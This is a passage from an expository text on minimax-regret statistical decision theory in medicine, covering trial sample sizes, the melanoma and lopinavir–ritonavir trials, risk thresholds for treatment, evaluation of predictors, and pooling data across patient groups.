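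Manski and Tetenov propose enrolling enough patients for some rule to be near-optimal, meaning that its maximum regret is at most a tolerance ε. If a planner will follow the sample averages, researchers can calculate the maximum regret of the empirical success rule for increasing trial sizes and choose the first that meets the tolerance.

Power does not provide this guarantee. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five recoveries per hundred people with a one-sided 5 per cent test, researchers need 1,236 patients per treatment. When the true difference is five points, regret is 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.01. But when it is about three points, the planner keeps the worse treatment more than half the time, and regret rises to its maximum of 0.017. A planner who chooses the treatment with the better average result has a maximum regret of 0.01 with 145 patients per treatment, less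 than an eighth as many.

Manski leaves the choice of ε to clinical researchers concerned with patient care. ε should be well below the smallest difference between treatments that doctors consider important, because regret already multiplies each loss by its probability. One suggestion is to set the two equal, but this allows too much regret. In one study of an ointment to prevent infection after minor surgery, the smallest difference of interest was five infections per hundred patients. With ε at 0.05, six patients per treatment would be enough. But in the worst state for such a trial, the treatments differ by about 22 infections per hundred, and the planner would choose the worse treatment nearly a quarter of the time.

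### The melanoma trial

The Multicenter Selective Lymphadenectomy Trial II (MSLT-II) enrolled patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, that had spread to the first lymph node draining the tumour. The investigators assigned 971 patients to dissection, in which surgeons removed the remaining nodes in the area, and 968 to observation, in which those nodes were monitored by ultrasound. They chose this size to have an 83 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in three-year survival from melanoma.

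In *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, Manski and Tetenov (2019) derive ε, the tolerable regret, from the investigators' figures. The investigators accepted a 17 per cent chance of missing a loss of 0.05, so ε is 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov also account for lymphoedema, a chronic swelling that dissection can cause. Patients who survive three years have a welfare of 1 and those who die have 0, and lymphoedema reduces either by 0.2, a figure based on a survey of patients. The planner chooses the treatment with the higher average welfare in the trial.

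In the worst state, which is extreme, half of the dissection patients survive without lymphoedema and the other half have it and die. Welfare after dissection is then either 1 or −0.2, with a variance of 1.2²/4 = 0.36. Observation adds a variance of at most 0.25. With N patients per treatment, the standard error is √(0.61/N), and maximum regret is 0.17 times this. Setting maximum regret equal to 0.0085 gives N = 244, which matches the exact calculation. A trial of 488 patients would therefore have been enough, about a quarter of the 1,939 that MSLT-II enrolled. Excluding implausible survival rates could only reduce the number needed.

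It is less clear that the investigators regarded a regret of 0.0085 as the limit. Their power calculation implies a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points for the difference in survival. A planner who kept the standard treatment unless the difference was significant in a two-sided 5 per cent test would have a maximum regret of about 0.018, reached when the true difference was just under three percentage points. The design therefore allowed about twice the regret that Manski and Tetenov infer from it. Following the averages in the full trial would have had a maximum regret of only about 0.003, so planners who use a large trial in this way are much better protected against regret than its designers required.

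A smaller trial has a higher maximum regret, even if it meets the tolerance. Reducing the trial from 1,939 patients to 488 doubles the standard error and so doubles the maximum regret of following the averages, from about 0.0043 to 0.0085 with the same welfare function. In the worst state, the smaller trial leads to about four fewer survivals, or the equivalent loss in welfare, per thousand future patients. If 50,000 people will face the choice, that is about 210 fewer survivals, which may well justify the extra recruitment. Because the tolerance is an average per person, a planner who uses only ε would choose the same trial size for a rare cancer as for a common one.

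The smaller trial also gives less information about everything else. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 500, a trial with 244 patients per treatment would have a 61 per cent chance of including no such case, against 14 per cent with 970. Even if the harm were fatal, it would lower average survival by only 0.002, well within ε, but doctors might protect the patients at risk if they knew about it. Regret is also an average over all the results the trial could have had. In the worst state, the planner with the smaller trial has a 77 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 23 per cent chance of losing nearly four survivals per hundred people. Kitagawa and colleagues object to judging rules by mean regret because a small average can hide large losses.

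A smaller trial, however, is cheaper, finishes sooner and needs fewer hospitals. Researchers could also compare more treatments with the same number of patients, which would have been impossible for MSLT-II at the conventional size.

### A trial that found "no benefit"

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors in China tested the drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir on patients with severe illness. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. Mortality was 5.8 percentage points lower with the drugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher. The median time to improvement was also a day shorter. The trial's report concluded that "no benefit was observed", and treatment guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health described the results as negative, citing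 the lack of statistical significance.

Manski objects that the data were weak evidence for the drugs, not evidence against them. The confidence interval contains zero, but zero has no special status within it. The estimate is equally far from zero and from a reduction of 11.6 points, so the data fit both equally well. Deferring to standard care was also hard to defend, because in early 2020 doctors had no established treatment for the disease with a good record.

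A planner who cared only about deaths and followed the empirical success rule would have used the drugs. The confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.059, the same as in the trial with 145 patients per treatment. The rule therefore has a maximum regret of about ten deaths per thousand patients, compared with about sixty for waiting for a significant result in a two-sided 5 per cent test. If the drugs had cut mortality from 25 to 15 per cent, a trial of this size would have found no significant difference about three times in five.

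The drugs turned out not to work. Later in 2020 the British RECOVERY trial compared them with usual care in about 5,000 hospital patients, and 23 per cent of those on the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 22 per cent of the others. A planner who had followed the Chinese averages would have given many people a useless treatment, with its side effects, but would have caused few if any extra deaths. This does not refute the rule, because maximum regret covers all the states that were possible at the time, and a planner who waited for significance would have been right only because the drugs happened not to work. The result also shows why welfare must include side effects. If these were as bad for a patient as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of death, the planner should subtract 0.01 from the estimated benefit of 0.058, leaving 0.048, and would still have chosen the drugs.

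### The dispute over clinical practice

In a July 2026 critique, Manski calls evidence-based medicine "a deeply ill enterprise" and blames three things for its reliance on significance tests. Medical students learn statistics by rote, researchers depend on biostatisticians who approve only conventional methods, and funders, journals and regulators demand those methods. Nobody gains by changing alone, so Manski expects reform only if leading institutions act together. The critique is the personal view of an economist who has worked on medical decisions for more than twenty years. It shows that the conventions have no basis in patient welfare, but does not estimate how many patients have received worse treatment because of them.

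Biostatisticians can accept much of this without giving up tests. The American Statistical Association warned in 2016 that nobody should base decisions only on whether a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, passes a threshold. Concluding that a treatment has no effect because its result is insignificant is a misuse of tests, since nothing in testing theory justifies it. The 1999 guidance also allows researchers to vary the Type I error rate with the plausibility of the hypothesis and the impact of the result. On this view, researchers should report estimates and their precision, and leave the choice of treatment to people who know what their patients value. A planner could then apply the empirical success rule to the published averages. In effect, Manski replies with the lopinavir–ritonavir case, where the report included the estimates but the guidelines relied on significance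 anyway.

Another defence of significance tests is that they protect medicine from many false claims. If researchers test fifty drugs that are only as good as standard care, about 25 will do better than it in their trials by chance, but only two or three will pass a 5 per cent test. Adopting one of these drugs is harmless when judged by regret. That is correct for one choice between two treatments, but once doctors have adopted a drug they may be unwilling to randomise patients in a further trial, and the drug may displace research on something better. Manski and Tetenov's calculations assume one trial followed by one choice, so they leave out these effects. A planner who expects more trials has a reason to keep a promising drug in research for longer, but this is a more direct argument for another trial than for a 5 per cent threshold.

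The threshold also distorts the evidence planners see. Suppose a drug's true benefit is one standard error and journals publish a trial only if its estimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The average published estimate is about 2.25 standard errors, more than twice the true benefit. The empirical success rule relies on unbiased averages, so a planner who follows published results can do much worse than single-trial calculations imply, unless researchers report every trial they run.

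## Acting on an estimated probability of illness

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know whether a patient is ill. A surgeon can watch a small lump or cut it out, and a woman at raised risk of breast cancer can have regular mammograms or take a preventive drug. The choice usually relies on an estimate of the patient's probability of illness, which researchers calculate from the records of similar people. A clinician who treats the estimate as exact is using as-if optimisation, like a planner who follows the averages in a trial. But the clinician can sometimes do better here by ignoring the data.

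### The threshold probability

Manski describes the choice as one between surveillance and aggressive treatment. Let p be the probability that a patient with certain observed characteristics is ill. An ill patient gains G in welfare from aggressive treatment compared with surveillance, and a healthy patient loses H, for example through side effects. Treatment can make the illness milder but does not change whether the patient has it, so p is the same under both options. Choosing treatment instead of surveillance changes expected welfare by

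pG − (1 − p)H.

This is zero when p equals the threshold probability,

p* = H / (G + H).

Treatment is better than surveillance only when p, the probability of illness, is above the threshold. Suppose a patient with a sore throat may have a bacterial infection or just an irritation, and the clinician can prescribe an antibiotic at once or wait for a laboratory result. If prescribing at once rather than waiting raises an infected patient's welfare by 0.2 and lowers an uninfected patient's by 0.05, the threshold is 0.05/0.25, or 20 per cent. The clinician only needs to know whether p is above or below 20 per cent.

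Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer with deriving this threshold in 1975, and find that guidelines seldom use it. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, recommends preventive treatment for women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.7 per cent. With exact predictions, that cutoff would be right only if treatment did about 58 times as much good to a woman who would otherwise develop cancer as it did harm to one who would not. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of the figure in the guideline's documentation, and think it odd that the same figure applies to women of every age and state of health.

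Much of the theory concerns a simpler case, in which treatment neutralises the disease. If surgery always removes any cancer present, a patient's welfare after surgery is the same whether or not the lump was malignant. This welfare is U, on a scale where a patient under surveillance has a welfare of 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. Surveillance then yields 1 − p on average and treatment yields U, so the threshold is 1 − U. The less harm the surgery does, the closer U is to 1 and the lower the risk at which a clinician should operate.

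This is the same problem as a trial of an innovation against a standard treatment with a known cure rate. Treatment has the known welfare U, and surveillance "succeeds" with the unknown probability 1 − p. The clinician's regret is therefore

regret = |p − (1 − U)| × the probability that the estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold.

If U is 0.6, the threshold is 40 per cent. For patients whose true risk is 70 per cent, surveillance is 0.3 worse than treatment. If one sample in ten produces an estimate below the threshold, regret is 0.03. Estimates of 45 and 95 per cent are equally good for these patients, because both lead the clinician to treat them.

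### No data, a random device and one patient

Suppose the clinician has no data, p could be anything from 0 to 1, and all patients must receive the same care. Surveillance has a maximum regret of U, which occurs if everyone is ill, and treatment has a maximum regret of 1 − U, which occurs if everyone is healthy. The smallest attainable maximum regret is the smaller of U and 1 − U, which is 1/2 when U = 1/2.

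If the clinician can confine p to a narrower range, the minimax-regret choice is to treat when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. This is as-if optimisation with the midpoint as the estimate. As with any choice made without data, it can depend on which states the clinician considers possible. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) proposes grading each state between 0 and 1, instead of simply including or excluding it, and weighting its regret by the grade.

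Randomizing can lower a clinician's maximum regret even though it gives no information about p. If the clinician treats with probability q, regret is (1 − U)q when everyone is healthy and U(1 − q) when everyone is ill. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at q = U. Maximum regret is then U(1 − U), or 1/4 when U = 1/2. In Manski's account, the clinician draws an estimate of p at random and acts on it, and so is not certain to be wrong in any state.

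Now suppose the clinician learns whether one randomly chosen patient was ill. The illness rate in this sample is either 0 or 100 per cent, so a clinician who acts on it treats everyone if that patient was ill and nobody otherwise. If p is below the threshold, this is a mistake when the observed patient was ill, which has probability p. Each mistake loses 1 − U − p, so

regret = p(1 − U − p).

This parabola peaks at p = (1 − U)/2, where it equals (1 − U)²/4. If p is above the threshold, the clinician makes a mistake when the observed patient was healthy. Write r for the probability of that, 1 − p. Each mistake loses U − r, so regret is r(U − r), which peaks at r = U/2 with a value of U²/4. Taking the larger peak gives

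maximum regret = ¼ max[(1 − U)², U²].

| U | Threshold | No data | Random device | Acting on one patient's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.203 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.203 |

At U = 1/2, acting on a single patient's outcome gives a maximum regret of 1/16, an eighth of the lowest the clinician can achieve with no data. When U is close to 0 or 1, acting on the outcome gives a higher maximum regret than ignoring it. Setting (1 − U)²/4 equal to U gives U² − 6U + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172. If U is below this value, always choosing surveillance has a lower maximum regret than acting on the outcome. By symmetry, always treating is better if U is above 0.828.

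Suppose U is 0.9, so treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk exceeds 10 per cent. The clinician observes one healthy patient, estimates the risk at zero and treats nobody. If the true risk is 55 per cent, the observed patient will be healthy 45 per cent of the time, and treating nobody then loses 0.45, so regret is 0.20. Treating everyone would never lose more than 0.1. One healthy patient is very weak evidence that the risk is below 10 per cent, and the raw illness rate does not reflect that weakness.

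A more cautious estimate avoids the problem. Adding one imaginary ill patient and one imaginary healthy one gives an estimated risk of one in three even if the observed patient was healthy, so the clinician treats everyone and maximum regret is 0.1. But the observation then has no effect on the decision. The rule with the smallest maximum regret, 0.067, is to treat everyone if the observed patient was ill and about two thirds of people if not.

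### Larger samples

With N observed patients, the natural estimate of p is the share of them who were ill. Manski bounds the maximum regret of acting on it with Hoeffding's inequality. Choose any margin δ. If the sample rate is within δ of p, a mistake can happen only when p is within δ of the threshold, so it loses at most δ. The sample rate overshoots p by more than δ with probability at most exp(−2Nδ²), and the same limit applies to undershooting. Only one of these errors can mislead the clinician in a given state, and the loss is then at most L, the largest loss in the state space. Hence

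maximum regret ≤ δ + L · exp(−2Nδ²).

If p could be anything, L is the larger of U and 1 − U. The bound holds for every δ, so the clinician can use the δ that makes it smallest. Like the earlier bound for trials, it is loose. With U = 1/2 and ten patients, the bound is 0.38 and the exact maximum regret is 0.038. With a hundred patients, the bound is 0.15 and the exact figure is about 0.01. Manski recommends computing the exact figure, which is easy because the number of ill patients in the sample has a binomial distribution.

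The number of patients a clinician needs before the data are worth following depends on the threshold. At the breast cancer guideline's threshold of 1.7 per cent, a clinician who treats everyone has a maximum regret of 0.017 on the scale where G and H add up to 1. A clinician who follows the illness rate in a small sample treats everyone if at least one person in it fell ill and nobody otherwise. This gives a maximum regret of 0.018 with 15 people in the sample and 0.0167 with 16, so a clinician with fewer than 16 observations would do better to ignore them and treat everyone. With 50, maximum regret falls to 0.003.

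### Accuracy and good decisions

Researchers usually judge a prediction method by its accuracy, without reference to any decision. The most common measure in statistics is mean squared error. As in a balanced trial, an estimate that is worse by this measure can lead to the same choices as a better one. With a sample of ten patients and U = 1/2, suppose one clinician estimates p by the sample rate, and a second rounds that rate to 0 if it is at most one half and to 1 if it is higher. If the true risk is 40 per cent, the sample rate has a mean squared error of 0.024 and the rounded estimate has 0.19, eight times as much. Yet both clinicians make the same choice after every possible sample, so they have the same regret in every state and the same maximum regret, 0.038.

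Manski points out that the direction of an error matters as well as its size. If the true risk is above the threshold, overestimating it does no harm, however large the error, and underestimating it matters only if the estimate falls below the threshold. Mean squared error weights both errors equally and does not depend on U, but it does limit regret. The clinician makes a mistake only if the estimate and the truth are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the loss cannot exceed the error in the estimate. Regret is therefore never larger than the square root of the mean squared error.

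Machine-learning researchers more often report accuracy on a test sample, data they did not use to fit the predictor. For a yes-or-no outcome, accuracy is typically the share of predictions that are right. Suppose U is 0.8 and every patient has a 30 per cent risk of illness. Predicting that nobody is ill is right 70 per cent of the time, and predicting that everybody is ill is right 30 per cent of the time. But treating everyone yields a welfare of 0.8 and surveillance yields 0.7, so a clinician who followed the more accurate prediction and chose surveillance would lose 0.1 per patient. Counting errors this way amounts to using a threshold of one half, a convention that Dominitz and Manski think makes sense only if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

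Medical researchers also use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible cut-off, it plots the share of ill patients whose predicted risk is above the cut-off against the same share for healthy patients. The area under the curve is a popular summary of a predictor's quality. The curve depends only on how the predictor ranks patients, so a predictor that gives every patient's exact risk and one that gives half of it have identical curves. But with a threshold of 40 per cent, a clinician who relied on the second would send a patient with a 60 per cent risk home for surveillance, because the predicted risk would be 30 per cent.

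The ROC curve also gives the probability of a test result among ill and healthy people, whereas a clinician needs the probability that a patient with a given result is ill. Suppose a diagnostic test is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and negative for 90 per cent of healthy people. If 1 per cent of those tested are ill, a person with a positive result has an 8 per cent chance of being ill, and if 20 per cent are ill, the chance is 69 per cent. The test's point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases, but if the threshold for treatment is a 40 per cent chance of illness, the clinician should treat only in the second.

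If a share π of patients are ill, treating those above a cut-off changes average welfare, compared with surveillance for all, by πG times the share of ill patients above the cut-off, minus (1 − π)H times the share of healthy patients above it. A clinician who knows π, G and H can therefore use the curve to find the best single cut-off. Manski goes too far in saying that he knows of no coherent way to use the curve in clinical decisions, but his objection does hold for the area under the curve, which ignores π, G and H.

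### Testing machine-learning predictors

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) argues that researchers should replace held-out testing with statistical decision theory ("OOS" stands for out-of-sample). One form of held-out testing is K-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split their data into K parts, fit the predictor on all but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat this for each part. Another is the public competition, such as Netflix's contest to predict which films its users would like, in which a referee scores every entry on hidden test data. Both scores depend on the data that someone happened to collect. Dominitz and Manski want researchers to compute performance over every sample that could have trained the predictor, every population that could have produced the sample, and every population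 in which someone might use the predictor. They would then summarise the results by maximum regret.

A serious defence of held-out testing is that it corrects for overfitting. A flexible predictor can fit the quirks of its training data, so its accuracy on those data is misleadingly high. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy on test sets is "the criterion for how good the model is", and that the method assumes only that the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The economist Matt Taddy wrote in 2019 that held-out testing had freed engineers from having to theorise about model quality. Dominitz and Manski reply that overfitting is no concern in Wald's framework, where researchers average performance over all possible samples, and that a test on past data provides little evidence about a different population. Taddy makes the second point too, calling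 machine learning "basically limited to predicting a future that looks mostly like the past".

The defence is strongest for a clinician who already has a predictor and will use it on patients like those in the test. Researchers can score the test by welfare instead of accuracy, counting U for each patient the clinician would treat, 1 for each healthy patient under surveillance and 0 for each ill one. With 2,500 test patients, the standard error of the average is at most 0.01. This measures how well the predictor works in the true state, without requiring a list of possible states. Maximum regret instead measures how badly a method could do before anyone has collected data, or in a population the test did not cover. The statistician David Cox made a similar distinction in his 2001 comment on Breiman, accepting black-box prediction for situations like those in the data but not for quite different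 ones.

Dominitz and Manski warn that held-out testing could also select a predictor whose maximum regret is nearly twice the smallest attainable. Their example is a predictor of liver failure that combines data on women and men. They get this figure by comparing the best way of combining the data with a much worse one, but they do not calculate how often a held-out test would select the worse one.

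Their later work computes the maximum regret of several standard predictors. It considers four equally common kinds of patient, all with U = 1/2, and a sample of ten patients of each kind. The state space is a grid of 194,481 combinations of the four risks. The table shows maximum regret when the clinician treats patients whose predicted risk is above one half.

| Prediction method | Any combination of risks possible | Risk never falls from one kind to the next |
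|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall illness rate, used for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Straight line fitted across the four kinds | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Logit curve, the usual choice in medicine | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Classifier that misclassifies as few sampled patients as possible | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Separate illness rate for each kind | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The calculations for the first three fitted predictors and the classifier use only 50 simulated samples per state, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences show that performance depends heavily on the state space. A logit curve can only rise or fall steadily from one kind of patient to the next. It works as well as four separate rates if the state space allows only risks that do the same, but no better than the overall rate if the risks can follow any pattern. More data would not help when any pattern is possible.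 The logit curve's maximum regret is then 0.31 with unlimited patients, higher than with forty, because the curve settles on one wrong prediction, whereas predictions from small samples vary enough for the clinician to be right sometimes.

Even exact predictions can lead to bad decisions if the clinician uses the same threshold for everyone. Suppose U is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for the four kinds of patient, so that the correct thresholds are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A clinician who knows every risk exactly but uses a common threshold of one half has a maximum regret of 0.30, the average distance between one half and the correct thresholds. No other common threshold does better. A clinician who knows nothing about the risks, but always treats the two kinds with a high U and never treats the other two, has a maximum regret of 0.20. The breast cancer guideline also uses a common threshold, although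 the benefits and harms of preventive treatment probably vary less among women than among the patients in this example.

Dominitz and Manski describe computing time as the main obstacle to studying more complex predictors. With four kinds of patient and 6,561 combinations of thresholds, each predictor required about 1.3 billion calculations of regret. Nobody can search the state space this way for a neural network with hundreds of inputs, but a hospital can test such a network on its own recent patients and score the results by welfare.

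## Pooling data from patients who differ

A clinician who treats a woman often has records of men with the same condition. Including them makes the sample larger but adds people whose risks may be different. Statisticians usually decide how much data to combine from patients with different covariates (observed characteristics such as sex, age or blood pressure) by trading off the bias of an estimate against its variance. A planner who cares about maximum regret faces a similar trade-off, but the best compromise can be different because an error in the estimate does harm only if it changes the treatment.

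### When one group's data are evidence about another

Suppose researchers followed N_w women and N_m men, and n_w women and n_m men fell ill. The number of ill men, n_m, has a binomial distribution that depends on the men's risk, p_m, but not on the women's risk, p_w. Any given result among the men therefore has the same probability whatever p_w is. A clinician can learn about p_w from the men's records only by assuming some link between the two risks.

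Manski expresses this through the shape of the state space. If p_w could be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of p_m, the possible pairs fill a square, and Manski calls the state space rectangular. Records of a thousand men, 700 of them ill, then rule out most values of p_m but no value of p_w. If the clinician is sure that the two risks differ by at most 0.1, the possible pairs form a diagonal band, and the same records narrow p_w to between about 0.57 and 0.83.

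### How few patients justify treating groups separately

In his 2004 article on heterogeneous populations, Manski asked how large a trial must be before a planner should let treatment depend on a covariate. The conditional empirical success rule gives each covariate group the treatment with the better average outcome among trial patients in that group. The alternative is to ignore the covariate and give everyone the same treatment.

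Suppose half the population are women, and the planner thinks any combination of cure rates is possible. In one possible state, treatment a cures all women and no men, and b does the reverse. A planner who knew this would cure everybody by giving a to women and b to men. A planner who ignores sex cures only half of them, however large the trial, so the maximum regret of ignoring sex is at least 0.5. For the conditional rule, Manski applies the earlier bound for two treatments to each group and averages over the groups, weighted by their population shares. With outcomes between 0 and 1 and one patient per treatment in each group, this gives 0.43, which is below 0.5. So four patients are enough to guarantee that using the covariate lowers maximum regret. The exact maximum regret of the conditional rule is 1/8, the same as that of the two-patient trial within each group.

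When the groups differ in size, the loss from ignoring the covariate is at most the population share of the smaller group. If women make up 10 per cent of patients, the bound guarantees that the conditional rule is better once the trial has 19 patients per treatment in each group, and exact calculation shows that two are enough. The 2003 working-paper version concluded that people who choose treatments use covariates too little. This is a strong claim to base on a state of nature in which every woman needs one drug and every man the other.

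In 2009, Stoye proved the sharper result that the minimax-regret rule keeps the groups separate, whatever the size of the trial, if the state space doesn't link them. The proof uses the game between the planner and nature, in which nature can do no better than to draw each group's cure rates independently. The results from men then carry no information about women, so the planner's best reply for each group uses only that group's results.

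For example, a trial of a hundred patients can be divided into more and more groups. The patients come in fifty pairs, with the two patients in each pair receiving different treatments, and the outcome is recovery.

| Number of equally common groups | Pairs of trial patients per group | Maximum regret of the minimax-regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.054 |
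| 50 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 1 in fifty groups, 0 in the rest | 0.48 |

With a thousand groups, 95 per cent of the population belong to groups with no patients in the trial, and the planner chooses their treatment by tossing a coin. This is close to the earlier case of exact blood pressure, in which the planner ignores the data.

### Is the criterion at fault, or the assumptions?

Suppose that in the last row of the table all fifty pairs favour b, because b cures everybody and a cures nobody. The minimax-regret planner still gives a to half of the people in the 950 unobserved groups, so about 47 in every hundred people go uncured. Stoye found this hard to accept, because medical researchers may want to know whether race affects a treatment, but would hardly ignore everything they had learned from white patients when treating Black patients. Stoye saw Manski's surprisingly small sample sizes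 as only an approximation to a stronger and "pathological" result, and therefore not as evidence that planners pool too much.

Much of the problem comes from the assumptions. A planner with a rectangular state space assumes that data on fifty groups provide no information about the fifty-first, which almost no clinician believes. In lecture slides, Manski asks whether any criterion that pools the data is reasonable when the planner has assumed nothing that connects the groups. If the fifty pairs favoured b, giving b to everyone would be disastrous for a group in which a cures everybody and b cures nobody.

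But the criterion also contributes. A Bayesian can think every combination of cure rates possible and still think it likely that the groups resemble each other. After fifty pairs that all favour b, this planner gives b to everyone. The minimax-regret planner can't make that judgement, because a state in which the groups have nothing in common counts as much as one in which they are alike. Without a prior, the only way to express the belief that the groups are similar is to exclude the states in which they are very different.

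### Limiting how much the groups can differ

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, assumes that each treatment's cure rate differs between groups by at most κ. In a balanced trial, ignoring the covariate minimises maximum regret if κ is below one cut-off, and keeping the groups separate does so if κ is above a second, higher cut-off. Both cut-offs are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a trial four times as large halves them. For the same κ, it can therefore be best to pool data from men and women in a small trial and to keep them separate in a larger one.

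Manski calls an assumption of this kind a bounded-variation assumption, and writes it as

p_m + λ₋ ≤ p_w ≤ p_m + λ₊,

where the clinician chooses the two limits. They need not be symmetric. One of Manski's examples compares Black and white men who are 50 and have high blood pressure. Given the other health disadvantages that Black men face, a clinician might be confident that their probability of dying before 70 is at least as high as that of white men, and at most 0.2 higher.

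The smallest case shows what such an assumption is worth. Return to the clinician who acts on a single patient's outcome, with welfare U under treatment and a threshold of 1 − U, but suppose that the patient was a man and the people to be treated are women. Let the two risks differ by at most λ. If the women's risk is below the threshold, the clinician makes a mistake with probability p_m. The loss, 1 − U − p_w, is greatest when p_w is as low as possible, at p_m − λ. Regret is then

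p_m(1 − U + λ − p_m),

which peaks at (1 − U + λ)²/4. The same argument on the other side of the threshold gives (U + λ)²/4, and maximum regret is the larger of the two. The formula holds as long as λ is no larger than U or 1 − U.

With U = 1/2, maximum regret is 0.063 if men and women have the same risk, 0.09 if the risks can differ by 0.1, and 0.25 if they can differ by 0.5. Since a coin toss also has a maximum regret of 0.25, the man's outcome is of some use for treating women as long as the risks differ by less than 0.5.

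### Weighted averages and the bleeding disorder

A clinician with records of both sexes can also give the men's records some weight, but less than the women's. The weighted estimate of the women's risk is

(w·n_w + (1 − w)·n_m) / (w·N_w + (1 − w)·N_m),

where w is between ½ and 1. At w = ½, every record counts equally, which is full pooling. At w = 1, the men's records don't count at all. Statisticians know this as a simple kernel estimate, and usually choose the weight to reduce mean squared error. Manski chooses it to minimise maximum regret.

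The example is immune thrombocytopenia, a disease in which low platelet counts make patients prone to bleeding. An emergency doctor has to judge whether a patient's bleed is critical, for example because it is inside the skull. Aggressive treatment stops a critical bleed but has side effects, and surveillance is better for any other bleed. Manski assumes that the probability of a critical bleed is between 0.2 and 0.6 for women and differs between the sexes by at most 0.1. He also assumes that U is 0.6, so the doctor should treat aggressively if the probability is above 0.4. The table shows the maximum regret for women.

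| Women in the sample | Men in the sample | Full pooling | Women's records only | Best weighted average | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.034 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.86 |

With ten patients of each sex, full pooling and no pooling are about equally good, and the best weighted average lowers maximum regret by a quarter. With five women and fifteen men, full pooling is better than using the women alone, and the best weighted average is much better than either. The exact weight hardly matters in the first row, where any weight from 0.7 to 0.9 gives a maximum regret of 0.030 or 0.031.

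Part of this gain comes only from breaking ties. Manski's doctor chooses surveillance whenever the estimate is exactly 0.4, which happens with ten women if four of them had a critical bleed. Tossing a coin in that case lowers the maximum regret of using the women's records alone from 0.040 to 0.028, slightly below the figure for the best weighted average. The ten men's records in the first row therefore add almost nothing beyond breaking ties. With five women, tossing a coin for ties lowers maximum regret only from 0.065 to 0.041. The best weighted average reaches 0.034, so the fifteen men's records do improve the choice.

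Full pooling can cause a loss that more data can't remove. Suppose the doctor has unlimited records of men and women in equal numbers, and the true probabilities are just over 0.35 for women and just over 0.45 for men. The pooled rate is then just over 0.4, so the doctor treats women who would be better off under surveillance, and loses nearly 0.05 per woman. That loss is larger than the 0.033 for twenty patients of each sex. A doctor with a very large sample should give the men's records almost no weight when choosing for women.

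The same idea extends to many groups, with one weight and one pair of limits for each. Ishihara and Kurisu (2025), reviewed in Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), replace each group's estimated treatment effect with a weighted average of that estimate and the effect in the whole trial. They choose the weight by minimising an upper bound on maximum regret. When the effect varies between groups within limits, this can do better than using either the group's estimate or the whole-trial effect alone. In a balanced trial with one group, pulling both cure rates towards the same value never changed the choice. Averaging across groups can change it, because the estimate moves towards the other groups' effect, which may have the opposite sign. If b does worse than a by 0.2 in a small group but better by 0.1 overall, a planner who gives the group's own estimate a weight of one quarter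 arrives at +0.025 and chooses b.

Acting on raw estimates can be plainly wrong when a decision depends on the size of an estimate as well as its sign. Opocher describes a 2026 paper by Yamin in which a planner divides a fixed budget among poor households, with only noisy estimates of how far each is below the poverty line. Treating the estimates as exact is inadmissible. Yamin proposes pulling each household's estimate towards values typical of the whole group before dividing the money.

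Knowledge of a population total also links groups, but it can reverse the direction of the inference. Suppose public records show that half of all patients are ill and that 30 per cent are obese, but not how many of the obese patients are ill. The overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size, so

0.5 = 0.7 · (rate among the others) + 0.3 · (rate among the obese).

Even without a sample, the rate among the others must therefore be between 29 and 71 per cent. If a sample shows that 90 per cent of obese patients are ill, the rate among the others must be about 33 per cent, and if it shows 20 per cent, the rate among the others must be about 63 per cent. A higher rate in one group is evidence of a lower rate in the other, so a clinician who pooled the samples would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

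### Limiting the rules instead of the states

Bounded-variation assumptions become hard to defend when there are dozens of covariates, since the planner needs a credible limit for every pair of groups. In 2018 Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed empirical welfare maximisation, in which the planner instead limits the treatment rules under consideration and assumes almost nothing about how the effect varies between people. The planner might consider every rule that gives b to people above some age, or every rule that adds up points for age and income and gives b to people above some score. The planner estimates the welfare that each rule would produce and adopts the one with the highest estimate. This is as-if optimisation applied to whole rules instead of single treatments.

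The estimate uses only the trial patients who received the treatment that the rule would have given them. Each is weighted by the inverse of the probability of receiving that treatment, so in a trial that assigns treatments by coin toss, each counts double.

| Age | Treatment | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | a | yes |
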